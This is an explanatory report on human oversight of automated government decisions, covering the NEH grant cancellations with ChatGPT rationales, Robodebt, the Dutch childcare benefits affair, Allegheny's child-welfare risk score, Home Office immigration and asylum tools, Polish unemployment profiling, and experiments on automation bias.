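The judge concluded that the mass cancellation was "without legal effect", according to a joint statement by the plaintiffs published by the American Historical Association (2026). She also permanently barred the government from enforcing it. The law firm Feldesman explains in *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants* (2026) that NEH has to reinstate the grants and the government may not spend the money on something else. However, the judge noted that recipients who want an order for the money itself,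 not just reinstatement, might have to bring another case in the Court of Federal Claims.

A trial court issued this judgment, so the government had a right to appeal and other courts need not follow it. The judge's view that her court could hear the case is probably the part most open to challenge. In 2025 emergency orders in two other disputes over cancelled grants, the Supreme Court sided with the government on that question, at least provisionally.

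### What ChatGPT added to a political decision

Most of these grants would probably have ended without ChatGPT. The executive orders, the staff ratings and Fox's keyword search all came first. On the day he first met NEH's leaders, Cavanaugh sent McDonald a spreadsheet called "Biden Grants". It listed 1,295 grants with about $322 million still unspent, which he presumed the government could claw back. McDonald testified that the aim was to start with "a clean slate" as far as possible.

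A "No" from ChatGPT appears to have given grants little protection. The judge counts 1,057 grants that DOGE ended because they carried the DEI label. If the cancellation lists held 1,477 grants, about 420 ended without the label. Another 40 or so unlabeled grants survived, which is about one in eleven of the roughly 460 that had no label.

A "Yes" from ChatGPT removed even that chance. Cavanaugh testified that a grant related to DEI could not go on the list of grants to keep. If all 1,057 labelled grants had kept the same one-in-eleven chance, about 90 more would have survived. ChatGPT's true effect was probably smaller, since many of those grants would have ended anyway because of the staff ratings and the keyword search. This rough estimate, based on counts from different documents, suggests that ChatGPT changed the outcome for dozens of grants rather than hundreds.

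Fox and ChatGPT agreed about some grants. Asked about a documentary on Jewish women who did slave labour during the Holocaust, Fox testified that it was "inherently related to DEI". Politics is enough to explain that cancellation, but not an objection to a whale skeleton. For the skeleton, ChatGPT seems to have supplied a reason that no official would have thought of.

ChatGPT mainly contributed a separate written reason for each of a very large number of grants, in less than three weeks. That made a blanket decision look like a review of individual projects. It may also have misdirected McDonald's objection. He argued that some rationales were too weak to justify cancelling a grant, but DOGE was also cancelling grants that had no DEI rationale, so he could have won the argument about a particular grant without saving it.

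ChatGPT's written reasons later helped the plaintiffs. Its rationale for ending the grant for a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black Americans in the years after the Civil War, cited the event's impact on Black civil rights. The judge found hundreds of cases in which the rationale rested solely on a group's race, sex or another protected trait, and she relied on them in ruling that the government had discriminated. If Fox and Cavanaugh had cancelled everything on the "Biden Grants" list without giving reasons, the plaintiffs could still have complained of political bias, but they would have had little more than Fox's list of search words to prove discrimination by race and religion.

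## Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits affair: warnings that stopped below the top

Between 2015 and 2019, an Australian scheme known as Robodebt demanded benefit repayments from hundreds of thousands of people, using a method that government lawyers had doubted before the scheme started. In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the tax authority wrongly stopped or reclaimed payments to tens of thousands of parents. In 2017, one of its legal specialists told her managers that it had treated one group of these parents unlawfully. Officials in both countries raised objections, but these did not reach the top. The cases in Tromsø and South Africa were different, because invented references went up the hierarchy after hardly anyone had looked at them.

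Robodebt was simple automation, not AI. The computer divided, subtracted and compared using rules that officials had written, not rules learned from data. The Dutch tax authority did use a learning model for part of its work, but people made many of the most damaging decisions.

### How income averaging created false debts

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office's records gave income for a whole year. *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the National Anti-Corruption Commission's investigation of six people involved in Robodebt, describes how the scheme estimated fortnightly income from the annual figure. The system spread a person's annual income evenly over 26 fortnights and compared each share with the earnings the person had reported. If the averaged figure was higher, the department asked the person to show that they had not under-reported, and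 demanded money back if they failed to do so.

Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in a warehouse from July to December, loses the job, and claims benefit from January to June, truthfully reporting no income. In this simplified example, the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 in that fortnight.

| Per fortnight | July–December (13 fortnights) | January–June (13 fortnights) |
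|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | None | A$500 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | She made no claim | A$50 |
| Apparent overpayment | None | A$450 |

Over 13 fortnights, the apparent overpayment comes to A$5,850, although she was entitled to every dollar. Averaging also understates her income for the months she worked in the warehouse, but she claimed nothing then, so the errors don't cancel out.

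Income averaging works for people whose pay hardly changes, but many people who claim benefits have casual or seasonal jobs. The Department of Human Services (DHS), which devised and ran the scheme, had evidence of the problem in 2014, when its own analysis showed that just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the amount that staff calculated by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). That figure doesn't measure the size of the differences.

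DHS had compared tax records with reported earnings for years, but a mismatch used to prompt an investigation. According to the law blog Barnold Law (2023), compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. They contacted the recipient and, if that didn't settle the matter, made the employer supply detailed pay records. Officials seldom averaged income, and when they did, they usually had the recipient's agreement and other evidence that the pay had been regular.

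Under Robodebt, officers no longer made enquiries, and recipients had to find the evidence themselves, sometimes for jobs they had held years earlier. The plan was for 866,857 of these interventions, which would have taken more than 43 years at the old rate.

In a pilot DHS ran in 2015, about 60% of recipients did not respond when the department tried to contact them. Officials called averaging a last resort, but the department used it when a recipient did not respond, so it could easily become the usual method. A brief on the pilot was drafted for the department's Secretary, Kathryn Campbell, but an email in November 2015 recorded that it was "not progressing to the Secretary".

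### How the legal doubts disappeared before the cabinet saw the plan

A second department, Social Services (DSS), was responsible for the law on benefits. In 2014 its lawyers advised that a debt calculated by averaging "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". The wording is cautious, but Cameron Brown, a former DSS director, told the Royal Commission that the advice was "as definitive as I've ever seen", SBS reported. David Mason, another DSS official, called the proposal "flawed" in an email that November, according to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*.

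In January 2015 a branch manager at DSS advised strongly against the plan in an email to Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary. She raised it with the head of DSS, probably only in general terms. DSS then sent DHS a list of its objections. Mark Withnell, a general manager at DHS, received the list and passed it to two colleagues with the instruction "DO NOT FORWARD". One of them, Scott Britton, sent back a reply that a third official had drafted. Britton added that no retrospective change in the law was needed, and later cited a section that allows averaging only in certain circumstances. Neither he nor the drafter was a lawyer.

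Withnell then removed any mention of averaging, or of a need to change the law, from the draft brief for the minister. DSS had objected to the averaging itself, but DHS kept the method. After more argument, the final brief said that legislation was necessary but did not make clear that averaging was the reason. Scott Morrison, the social services minister and later prime minister, signed it on 20 February 2015.

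On 25 March the cabinet's budget committee approved a proposal that did not mention averaging or legislation and promised "no change to how income is assessed or overpayments calculated". The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Withnell had deliberately misled two DSS officials by telling them that the scheme would not involve averaging. Wilson had also accepted DHS's assurances that it would not. DSS, which had the legal expertise, therefore withdrew its objection to a plan that had not really changed.

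### What ministers knew

The committee could hardly have spotted this itself. It met for four to six hours at a time in the weeks before the budget, and the proposal was one of 51 from social services alone. Members mostly read the finance department's short summary and paid little attention to the attached papers.

Morrison had also seen the February brief, and two official inquiries disagree about what he should have done. The Royal Commission, which reported in 2023, said he had been told that the law needed to change and was not entitled to accept a paper implying the opposite without asking why. The National Anti-Corruption Commission, which cleared him of corrupt conduct in March 2026, concluded that he could rely on the department heads who had signed the proposal. It reasoned that if he had asked, he would have been told that DSS now understood the scheme better.

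He would probably have received that answer to a general question. But if he had asked to see the legal advice that led the department to change its position, officials would have had trouble producing any. The 2014 DSS opinion was against the method, and the next opinion that investigators describe dates from 2017.

Alan Tudge became the minister in charge of DHS in February 2016. In early 2017, after heavy public criticism, he had the department add a manual step before the system averaged anyone's income. If the recipient had sent nothing else, the official carrying out that step presumably still had only the annual figure, and could confirm the arithmetic without learning whether the debt was real. Tudge did not reconsider the averaging or the burden of proof. He believed the cabinet's decision bound him, and some of the information DHS gave him was inaccurate. By July 2017 he knew that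 at least two people had died by suicide and that their families saw the scheme as a factor.

### Staff, lawyers and watchdogs who objected

Colleen Taylor, a DHS compliance officer, saw that the new process did not collect the information needed to work out a debt. In early 2016 she raised this with her supervisor and an internal help desk, and then with her assistant director and director. On 25 January 2017, Campbell emailed all staff to say that the way DHS assessed income had not changed. Taylor wrote to her the same day, and retired a few months later. The Royal Commission found that Campbell failed to engage with Taylor's concerns. The Department of Social Services' *Robodebt saga shows need for frank and fearless public service* quotes with approval Taylor's warning that "we should not be the ones stealing from our customers".

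DHS's lawyers also had doubts. On 6 January 2017, an acting head of the department asked for advice on whether averaging was lawful. DHS had never obtained legal advice on Robodebt's use of averaging, although the scheme had been running for 18 months. An in-house lawyer, Gladman, told a senior colleague that the arguments in favour of averaging were "weak" and urged the department to consult the government's own law office, according to InDaily's *Govt robodebt legal advice ‘lame, unconvincing’* (2023).

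The advice never reached the person who had asked for it. The Royal Commission found that Campbell had stopped the work because she feared the Ombudsman, an independent watchdog, would discover that the scheme was unlawful. It also found that the department's chief counsel had kept quiet because she knew her superiors did not want to be told to get outside advice. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later investigated both women and found that neither had acted corruptly.

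Other objections came from outside the department. InDaily's *Tax office raised robodebt data concerns* (2022) reports that a director at the tax office asked DHS in 2017 to "cease and desist" from using the office's data until DHS gave assurances about how it was using them, but DHS insisted on continuing. DHS also hired the consultancy PwC to help fix the scheme. It paid the full fee but never took delivery of PwC's critical report.

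The Ombudsman had the best chance of stopping the scheme, but he depended on documents from the departments he was investigating. DSS left the 2014 legal advice out of its first response, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman or tried to. DSS later sent the advice with a new opinion supporting the scheme, and claimed that the 2014 advice concerned a different proposal. In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported that the system complied with the law.

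DHS avoided a court ruling that could have settled the question. In a test case, it recalculated a woman's debt from her actual income instead of defending the averaged figure, according to InDaily's *Department ignored legal advice on robodebt* (2022). The scheme ran for another eight months after the department received adverse legal advice on the case. The government stopped using averaging as the sole basis for debts in November 2019, after its most senior legal adviser said that aspects of it were unlawful.

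### The cost, and the inquiries of 2025 and 2026

Counts of the people affected vary. In 2022 Bill Shorten, then the responsible minister, said the government had unlawfully raised about A$1.2 billion from 433,000 people, according to TRT World's *Australia to probe scheme that ripped $1.2B from welfare recipients*. A year later the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* put the number of victims at more than 500,000.

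In a first settlement in 2020, the government agreed to repay A$751 million plus A$112 million in interest, according to The Conversation. Victims appealed for more after the Royal Commission's report, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation. The Federal Court approved this on 23 June 2026. About 125,000 people had registered, according to The New Daily (2026), so the average payment will be about A$3,800. The New Daily puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, while the 2015 plan was supposed to save about A$1 billion.

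The National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) at first declined to investigate the six people the Royal Commission referred to it. It reversed that decision after its own inspector found that its head had mishandled a conflict of interest. In March 2026 the NACC reported that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and the other four had not. It did not refer either of them to prosecutors, because key admissions could not be used in a criminal trial. The NACC heard all 39 witnesses in private. Independent Australia's *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all* criticises this as a failure to let the public judge the evidence.

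### The Dutch risk model and the decisions around it

The Dutch tax authority also pays childcare benefit. From 2013 it used a risk model trained on earlier applications to identify features associated with mistakes. The model scored each application for risk, and officials reviewed the highest-scoring ones by hand. One of the features was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. In 2020 the country's data protection authority ruled that using this feature was unlawful and discriminatory.

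Amnesty International found that the officials who reviewed these applications received no explanation of the score. They knew that a family had a high risk score, but not whether the reason was a missing contract or a foreign passport. They could ask the parents for more paperwork, but they had little basis for objecting to the selection because they could not tell when it was unfair.

Officials selected some of the harmed parents without the model. In the case known inside the authority as CAF 11 Hawaï, a fraud team suspected a childminding agency in Eindhoven, and officials stopped the benefits of about 300 parents because they were its customers. Most of these parents then had to do without childcare.

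The authority's reading of the law made the consequences much worse. Parents had to pay part of the childcare bill themselves, and those who could not prove they had paid their full share could lose the whole year's benefit. A mother who had received €10,000 and had no receipt for €300 might have to repay all of it. The highest administrative court accepted this reading until October 2019. Even a perfectly accurate model would have referred such families to officials who demanded the full amount.

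### The memorandum of March 2017

In December 2016 a manager in the benefits division asked Sandra Palmen, who coordinated its specialist legal advice, to look at how it was handling the Eindhoven case. The following March, the court ruled that the authority had broken the rules when it stopped these parents' benefits. In a memorandum dated 13 March 2017, Palmen wrote that some parents' objections had gone unanswered for more than two years and that officials had used the wrong legal grounds, according to the trade publication Nextens. She advised the authority to change course completely and compensate the parents.

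Her managers discussed the memorandum at an awayday on 14 March and set up a working group on compensation, which met twice that month without discussing the memorandum as a separate item. They did not take it to the director-general, the head of the tax authority, because they wanted to wait for an inquiry by the National Ombudsman. A court had just ruled against the authority, and the parents had been without their money for years, which weakened the case for waiting. The authority did not follow the advice to compensate them.

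The government later commissioned PwC to trace what had happened to the memorandum. PwC quotes a message saying that a coordinator like Palmen escalates to the management team. That team was responsible for the division she was criticising, and once it had decided to wait, she had no obvious next step.

The memorandum did not reach Parliament for another three years. Nobody gave it to the committee advising the government on compensation. An official showed it to government auditors in 2020, but they left it out of their report because they learned nothing new from it about when senior people had known of the problems. Parliament received it in October 2020 with the author's personal opinions removed, and in full that December.

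In a written answer published by the Tweede Kamer (2021), the lower house of parliament, the government accepted that following Palmen's memorandum could have prevented a great deal of suffering, at least for the 300 or so Eindhoven parents. It might have helped other parents less, since it concerned a single case. The cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021. Researchers later tested whether the scandal had made Dutch civil servants more careful with a machine's advice. Some parents still can't see the evidence against them. Their lawyers told RTL Nieuws that the authority withholds the underlying documents even when they explicitly request them.

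### What stopped the warnings

Robodebt's savings target came before its legal basis. DHS managers were under pressure to review more cases, and the Royal Commission concluded that the government could not have made the promised savings without averaging. Anyone who questioned averaging was therefore also questioning about A$1 billion that the government was counting on. Without a savings target, the official who wrote "may not be lawful" would only have been asking for a correction.

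Leaving legal advice in draft lets a department know of a problem without officially having been told. In August 2018 an outside law firm, Clayton Utz, gave DSS a draft opinion that the averaging was unlawful, and DSS never had it finalised. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments either finalise a draft within three months or record why they decided not to. This rule would take little effort to follow, and it would show who decided to leave unwelcome advice in draft.

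Officials were also afraid of their seniors. One told the Royal Commission that a deputy secretary had screamed at her for about an hour and that she had never complained, The Canberra Times reported. When the same deputy secretary asked for legal views in January 2017, she wrote of wanting to "not scare the horses", and a lawyer reading that would know which answer was welcome.

Each manager who softens a warning may have an innocent reason, such as wanting to sound measured, but the effects add up. If warnings must go through four managers and each passes on half of those they receive, only one in sixteen reaches the top. Because each layer filters what it passes on, longer hierarchies stop more objections as well as more errors.

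A warning attached to a proposal doesn't depend on each manager's willingness to repeat it. Australia's budget rules now require departments to attach any legal advice on whether a proposal needs a change in the law, so ministers can read the lawyer's own words. The rule would have put the 2014 opinion in front of the cabinet committee, unless officials had argued, as they later did to the Ombudsman, that it concerned a different scheme. The rule's usefulness also depends on what departments ask their lawyers. DHS sought legal advice three times in 2015 but never explicitly asked whether averaging was lawful.

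Staff also need a way to send warnings without going through their own managers. Michael McDonald, the acting chairman whom DOGE overruled, could at least object directly to the people making the decisions. In the four-manager example, adding a direct route to someone independent would raise the chance of a warning getting through from about 6% to 53%, even if that route worked only half the time. The person who receives the warning must have no stake in the answer. Taylor's message reached the top of her department, but it went to the woman who had told all staff that day that nothing had changed.

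## Caseworkers and supervisors: the Allegheny child-welfare score and the Home Office's immigration tools

A caseworker who disagrees with a risk score can usually override it herself, without writing to the head of her department as Colleen Taylor did over Robodebt. The people who design the system decide how much work an override takes, and they often require more of an official who disagrees with the computer than of one who agrees. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff on the child welfare hotline need a supervisor's approval to close certain high-scoring cases. At Britain's Home Office, officials have to explain why they reject a computer's recommendation in an immigration case, but they can accept one without giving a reason.

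### What the Allegheny score predicts

When someone calls Allegheny County's hotline to report suspected child abuse or neglect, a call screener decides whether to send an investigator. Screeners have had a risk score to help them since August 2016, and the county still uses it, according to the 2026 version of the county Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes the first version of the Allegheny tool, which used two models. One estimated the chance that officials would later place the child outside the home, and the other estimated the chance that somebody would call the hotline about the child again. Both drew on county records of everyone connected with the call, including their past contact with child welfare, use of public benefits, criminal justice history and behavioural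 health. The tool converted each estimate to a number from 1 to 20 and showed the screener the highest number for any child on the call.

Neither model predicts abuse itself. Officials decide on placement, so a family may score highly partly because the agency has tended to remove children from families with similar records. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites researchers who argue that such biases become embedded in the Allegheny tool.

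If any child had a placement score of 18 or more, the tool labelled the call a "mandatory screen-in". The label exaggerates, since the screener could still close the case if a supervisor approved. She needed no approval to investigate a family with a low score. (Pennsylvania's rules require an investigation for some calls, such as those about sexual abuse, whatever the score.)

The extra step therefore pushes screeners towards investigating. That is defensible if missing a child in danger is worse than an unnecessary visit, but an investigation can be traumatic for a family.

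De-Arteaga and colleagues studied the first version of the tool. The county introduced a second version in December 2018, after an independent evaluation, according to Allegheny County's *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019).

### What screeners did when the scores were wrong

Some time after the launch, the county discovered that the tool had been showing some wrong scores. Database queries were returning zeros instead of real values, so a parent with a long record might appear to have none. Most of the wrong scores were close to correct, but some were far off. The county disclosed the fault, a step De-Arteaga and colleagues praise as unusual.

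The fault created a rare natural experiment, because nobody could ethically show screeners false scores on purpose. The researchers recalculated the correct scores and compared them with the ones screeners saw. Their data, from January 2015 to December 2017, covered 11,802 calls on which the screener had a choice.

| Calls | Share that screeners sent for investigation |
|---|---|
| All calls in the study, both before and after the launch | About 45% |
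| Correct placement score of 18 or more, before the launch | 58% |
| Correct placement score of 18 or more, after the launch | 71% |
| Tool showed the mandatory label | 66% |
| Tool showed the mandatory label by mistake | 57% |
| Score of 11–15 on screen, correct score higher | Almost 60% |
| Score of 11–15 on screen, all other calls | About 30% |

The rise from 58% to 71% suggests that screeners paid attention to the tool, but they didn't follow it blindly. They closed about a third of the calls with the mandatory label, and 43% of those where the label was a mistake. Except at the very top of the scale, they were better at noticing scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Even when the placement score on the screen was more than 12 points too low, they were as likely to investigate a high-risk family as if the label had appeared.

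Screeners could do this without suspecting a fault. A screener who had just heard a caller describe a dangerous home would want to investigate regardless of the score. She could also open the county's records, where the correct history still appeared. Dutch officials reviewing childcare benefit claims also received a bare risk score, but the Allegheny screeners had a much better basis for disagreeing with the score they were given.

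One limit of the study is that it measured screeners against the corrected score, which is only another prediction. A family wrongly scored as an 18 might have been a 17, and an investigation might still have been right. The outcomes of the visits give some reassurance. Among calls showing a score of 11 to 15, investigators opened a case for more than half of the families whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others. Another limit is that most screeners had learned the job before the score existed. These staff will gradually leave, and De-Arteaga and colleagues don't know whether people who start work with a score on the screen will develop the same judgement.

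The screeners apparently didn't discover the fault through their overrides. Each override dealt with one family, and a supervisor who approved it had no particular reason to think the software was broken. De-Arteaga and colleagues think screeners might have spotted the problem if the tool had displayed the data behind each score, but might also have trusted that display and stopped opening the records. A monthly count of overrides, with the reasons for them, would have been a safer way to look for a pattern.

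### Race, the score and the screener

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng et al., 2022) compared the decisions of Allegheny's workers with those the score alone would have produced. According to the summary in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, the score's decisions were racially biased, and workers reduced the bias by overriding wrong decisions.

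That comparison is hypothetical, because Allegheny never used the score alone to decide which families to investigate. To estimate what would have happened if it had, a researcher has to choose a cut-off above which every family is investigated, and a different cut-off could change the racial gap. A smaller gap also doesn't prove that the decisions were more accurate. The county could fairly reply that it never meant the score to be used alone, since it describes the score as extra information to use with clinical judgement. But the finding does count against removing the screener, or making overrides so difficult that the score determines the outcome in practice.

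De-Arteaga and colleagues instead compared investigation rates before and after the launch. The rate fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for White children. Together with Cheng's result, this suggests that screeners kept out much of the bias the score would have added, and that the tool only slightly reduced existing disparities.

A score can also correct its users' judgment. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, found that access to a risk score reduced racial disproportionality in investigations of low-risk children. The paper explains that a low score may have prompted workers to compare a Black child with other low-risk children instead of relying on a stereotype. The result may depend on the local population and the workers' training. Still, an agency that wants this benefit and also wants screeners to catch the score's errors needs screeners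 who take the score seriously and feel free to depart from it.

### Reasons for rejecting, none for accepting

The Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) tool searches immigration records and recommends what officials should consider doing next. It has operated since 2019–20, and the government says an official reviews every recommendation (Eastern Eye, 2024).

Privacy International, a campaign group based in London, spent a year requesting documents about the tool. Its *Automating the hostile environment* reports that the training materials mention recommendations about deportations, bail conditions and the scheme under which EU citizens apply to stay in Britain. The tool uses data on people's health, detention and electronic monitoring, among much else. Officials have to give an explanation only when they reject a recommendation, and they have longer to change a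 rejection than an acceptance.

Privacy International asks what would stop officials with heavy caseloads from rubber-stamping the recommendations. The Home Office, quoted by the ICO, the British data protection regulator, says that IPIC doesn't make decisions or profile people, and that it wasn't trained on data. It applies written rules to find records that meet certain conditions. Staff accept a recommendation if the action is appropriate and reject it if not, and they have no targets for either.

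The lack of a target for acceptances is a safeguard, because managers can't demand a certain share of them. But an official who is behind with her cases still has an incentive to accept, because accepting requires no writing, so she can finish more cases. Privacy International's account doesn't include an acceptance rate, so the documents show an incentive to rubber-stamp but not how often officials do it.

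Privacy International complained to the regulator on 18 August 2025 about IPIC and a second tool, used to review electronic monitoring. Computer Weekly reports that the submission runs to 94 pages and follows a successful complaint about GPS tags. Privacy International's *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* suggests that the complaint was still open and the tool still in use in May 2026.

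### What an explanation costs

A small requirement can change many decisions. Suppose an official would work an extra hour to avoid either accepting a bad recommendation or rejecting a good one. If she thinks a recommendation has probability *p* of being wrong, rejecting it is worth 60*p* − 60(1 − *p*) = 120*p* − 60 minutes to her. When rejecting takes no extra effort, she rejects whenever *p* is above 50%.

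Now suppose she has to spend 12 minutes writing a reason. She rejects only if 120*p* − 60 is more than 12, so *p* has to be above 60%. If she instead has to spend half an hour getting a supervisor's approval, *p* has to be above 75%. She will therefore accept some recommendations that she believes are probably wrong, even if she is neither lazy nor biased.

If officials also have to spend 12 minutes writing reasons for each acceptance, the threshold returns to 50%. But explaining 100 acceptances would take 20 hours, and officials would soon paste the same sentence into every box. Asking for reasons on a random tenth of acceptances would take two hours. This would barely change the threshold, but an official who had not opened the file would struggle to write a convincing reason.

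There are good arguments for requiring more of someone who rejects a tool's recommendation than of someone who accepts it. Designers can learn where a rule goes wrong from written reasons for rejections, and they learn much less from acceptances. Requiring a supervisor's approval also adds a second person who may notice something, which in Allegheny protects children whom a tired screener might otherwise have missed.

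The Home Office's rule is harder to defend on that ground. If IPIC recommends that officials consider deporting someone, agreeing is the easy option and could also do that person the most harm. Requiring a reason for the more harmful outcome would make more sense, whether the tool or the official proposed it. Canada's federal government has a related rule, which requires more review as the stakes rise. A rule based on harm wouldn't settle the matter in Allegheny, where closing a case and investigating a family can both do serious harm.

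### Asylum summaries that caseworkers have to search to disprove

The Home Office has also tested a language model that summarises asylum interviews, whose transcripts can run to 50 pages or more. An official who doubts a summary has to spend time finding the relevant passage in the transcript, because the model makes no recommendation that she could reject instead.

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers two eight-week pilots in 2024. Caseworkers with AI summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average than a comparison group. That is a 32% saving, which implies a review took about 49 minutes instead of 72. Caseworkers logged their own times, for 334 cases in the test group and 95 in the comparison group.

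Technical specialists checked every summary before a caseworker saw it, and removed 9% because they were inaccurate or left something out. Among users, 23% were not fully confident in the summaries that remained, which is about six people if the figure comes from the survey with 26 responses. Only 42% of respondents thought the summary gave them the right amount of information, although 65% wanted to keep using it.

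The department reviewed a sample of decisions and found similar quality in both groups. It concluded that the tool did not affect decision quality, a stronger conclusion than the pilot supports. Specialists had already removed the summaries they knew to be bad, so the pilot didn't test how caseworkers respond to them. Interviewees said the summaries had not influenced their decisions, but people are bad at judging what influenced them, and a summary is meant to shape how its reader understands a case.

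Saving 23 minutes on each of 1,000 cases would save about 383 hours. If 9% of the summaries were faulty and nobody removed them, 90 faulty summaries would remain, or one for every four and a quarter hours saved. Some faults would be trivial, but a summary that omits a threat against the applicant could contribute to a wrongful refusal. Having specialists check every summary would probably use up the time saved, because they would have to read the transcript to do it properly. The model may well have improved since 2024, so the department should measure the error rate again before deciding how much checking to do.

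An easier improvement would be to show where each statement came from. The designers left page references out of the pilot to keep the tool simple, and some users said they saved little time as a result. With references, a caseworker could take a few minutes to check the two or three statements that matter most to the claim.

The Home Office tested a second tool, which finds and summarises information about conditions in asylum seekers' home countries. Caseworkers have to open the full policy document before relying on an answer, so accepting the tool's text takes some effort too. The tool still saved an average of 37 minutes a case, and users reported that it gave enough information and references for 82% of their queries.

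Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) objects that summarising interviews with people whose first language is not English adds to the risk of misinterpretation. According to a legal opinion reported by EIN, an immigration law information service, both tools create new text for the caseworker to consider instead of just indexing the sources, and this could help applicants to challenge decisions.

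By 25 November 2025, all asylum decision-makers had access to the country information tool, and the department planned to introduce the summaries in the new year, according to Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2025). It is unclear whether that happened on time. The summary tool was not yet in operational use according to an undated answer in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*. On 28 April 2026, when asked how the department was monitoring the early use of both tools, Home Office minister Alex Norris said that caseworkers cannot use the summary tool to decide a claim (Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*, 2026). That is true in the sense that the tool doesn't produce a decision, but a caseworker can still read the summary and skim the transcript.

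### Poland's 1% and how to read an override rate

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a computer to sort unemployed people into three groups. The first group needed little help, the second could apply for most kinds of help, and the third, for people with serious difficulties, got almost none in practice. HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018) gives the groups' shares as 2%, 65% and 33%. The computer scored 24 pieces of information about each person, most of which clerks collected in an interview with a fixed set of possible answers.

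Clerks could change the result. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, early statistics showed that they did so in just under 1% of cases. Later figures were still below 4%.

The other evidence makes it hard to believe that the computer was right 99% of the time. In the government's evaluation, 44% of job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work and 80% said that it should change. The state audit office found that it was ineffective and could lead to discrimination. Clerks mostly lacked the time to consider each result, and some feared trouble with their supervisors if somebody later questioned a change. They had to justify a category only if it differed from the computer's.

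The number of changes also understates how often clerks disagreed. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) found that clerks were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to overrule it, and that some worked around it without openly correcting it. A clerk who thinks a woman belongs in the second group can choose interview answers that put her there, and the computer then records that the clerk accepted its result.

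Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations and officials override ten. At least three different situations could produce that figure.

| Situation | Recommendations that are wrong, or would have been | Recorded overrides | Wrong results that stand |
|---|---|---|---|
| The advice is good and officials check it | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| The advice is poor and hardly anyone checks | 200 | 10 | 190 |
| The advice is poor and officials adjust the answers first | 200 | 10 | 0 |

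If a share *e* of the recommendations is wrong, and officials override a share *d* of the wrong ones and a share *f* of the right ones, the override rate is *ed* + (1 − *e*)*f*. That rate alone isn't enough to work out all three shares. A high rate is just as ambiguous, because officials may be catching errors or ignoring good advice, and laboratory experiments have found both habits.

Knowing what a system was designed to do helps in interpreting how often officials reject its recommendations. IPIC's rules start from the widest possible pool of records, which managers can then narrow, so officials ought to find quite a few recommendations unsuitable. A 1% rejection rate would be more worrying there than in a system that recommends only clear-cut cases. In Poland, internal ministry documents show that officials tuned the formula on pilot data to put about 60% of people in the middle group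 and 20% in each of the others. They had not estimated anyone's chances of finding work, so even a diligent clerk would have had trouble telling which results were wrong.

The Allegheny study is more informative than a single override rate, which would show only how often screeners disagreed with the tool. Screeners overrode 43% of the mistaken labels and 34% of all labels, so they were somewhat more likely to override the tool when it was wrong. Other agencies could make the same comparison without waiting for a tool to malfunction, by giving staff closed cases in which some of the recommendations are deliberately wrong.

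A supervisor can also pick 20 accepted recommendations at random and have an experienced colleague decide the same cases from the file, without seeing the computer's answer. In the second situation in the table, about 19% of the accepted results are wrong, so she should find about four errors, and the chance of finding none is about 1.4%. In Poland, somebody would first have had to define the right group.

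The Polish Constitutional Court ruled in 2018 that parliament, not the government, should have decided which data the system used. The government scheduled the system's abolition for December 2019.

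## Experiments on how officials treat machine advice

Experimenters decide in advance which advice will be wrong, so they can count how many people follow wrong advice, which an agency cannot do from its override rate alone. Most of these experiments use invented cases, and many participants have never worked in government, so the results are better evidence of how people judge advice than of how often real departments make mistakes.

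### Three Dutch experiments on predictions about teachers

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, two scholars of public administration, ran three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants saw a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, along with other evidence that contradicted it. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. They were testing for automation bias and for selective adherence, which means following advice more readily when it matches what one already believes.

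| Study | Participants | Deferred more to the algorithm than to the expert? | Followed advice selectively? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 605 members of the public | No | Not tested |
| 2 | 904 members of the public | No | Yes |
| 3 | 1,345 civil servants | No | No |

In the second study the researchers also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to an ethnic minority that people often stereotype negatively. It made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert.

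The finding on automation bias concerns only whether people defer more to an algorithm than to a human expert. If 40% of participants followed a mistaken algorithm and 40% followed a mistaken expert, the comparison would show no extra deference to the machine, but four in ten participants would have accepted the algorithm's mistake, which is the rate that matters to a minister. The result is still evidence against the idea that people become less careful simply because a computer produced the advice. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc warn that this could change as officials get used to such tools and come to trust them.

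### Did a scandal make Dutch officials more careful?

The third study is the most relevant here because its participants were civil servants. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran it shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and found no selective adherence. They suggest this was because the scandal had made officials more aware of discrimination and biased algorithms.

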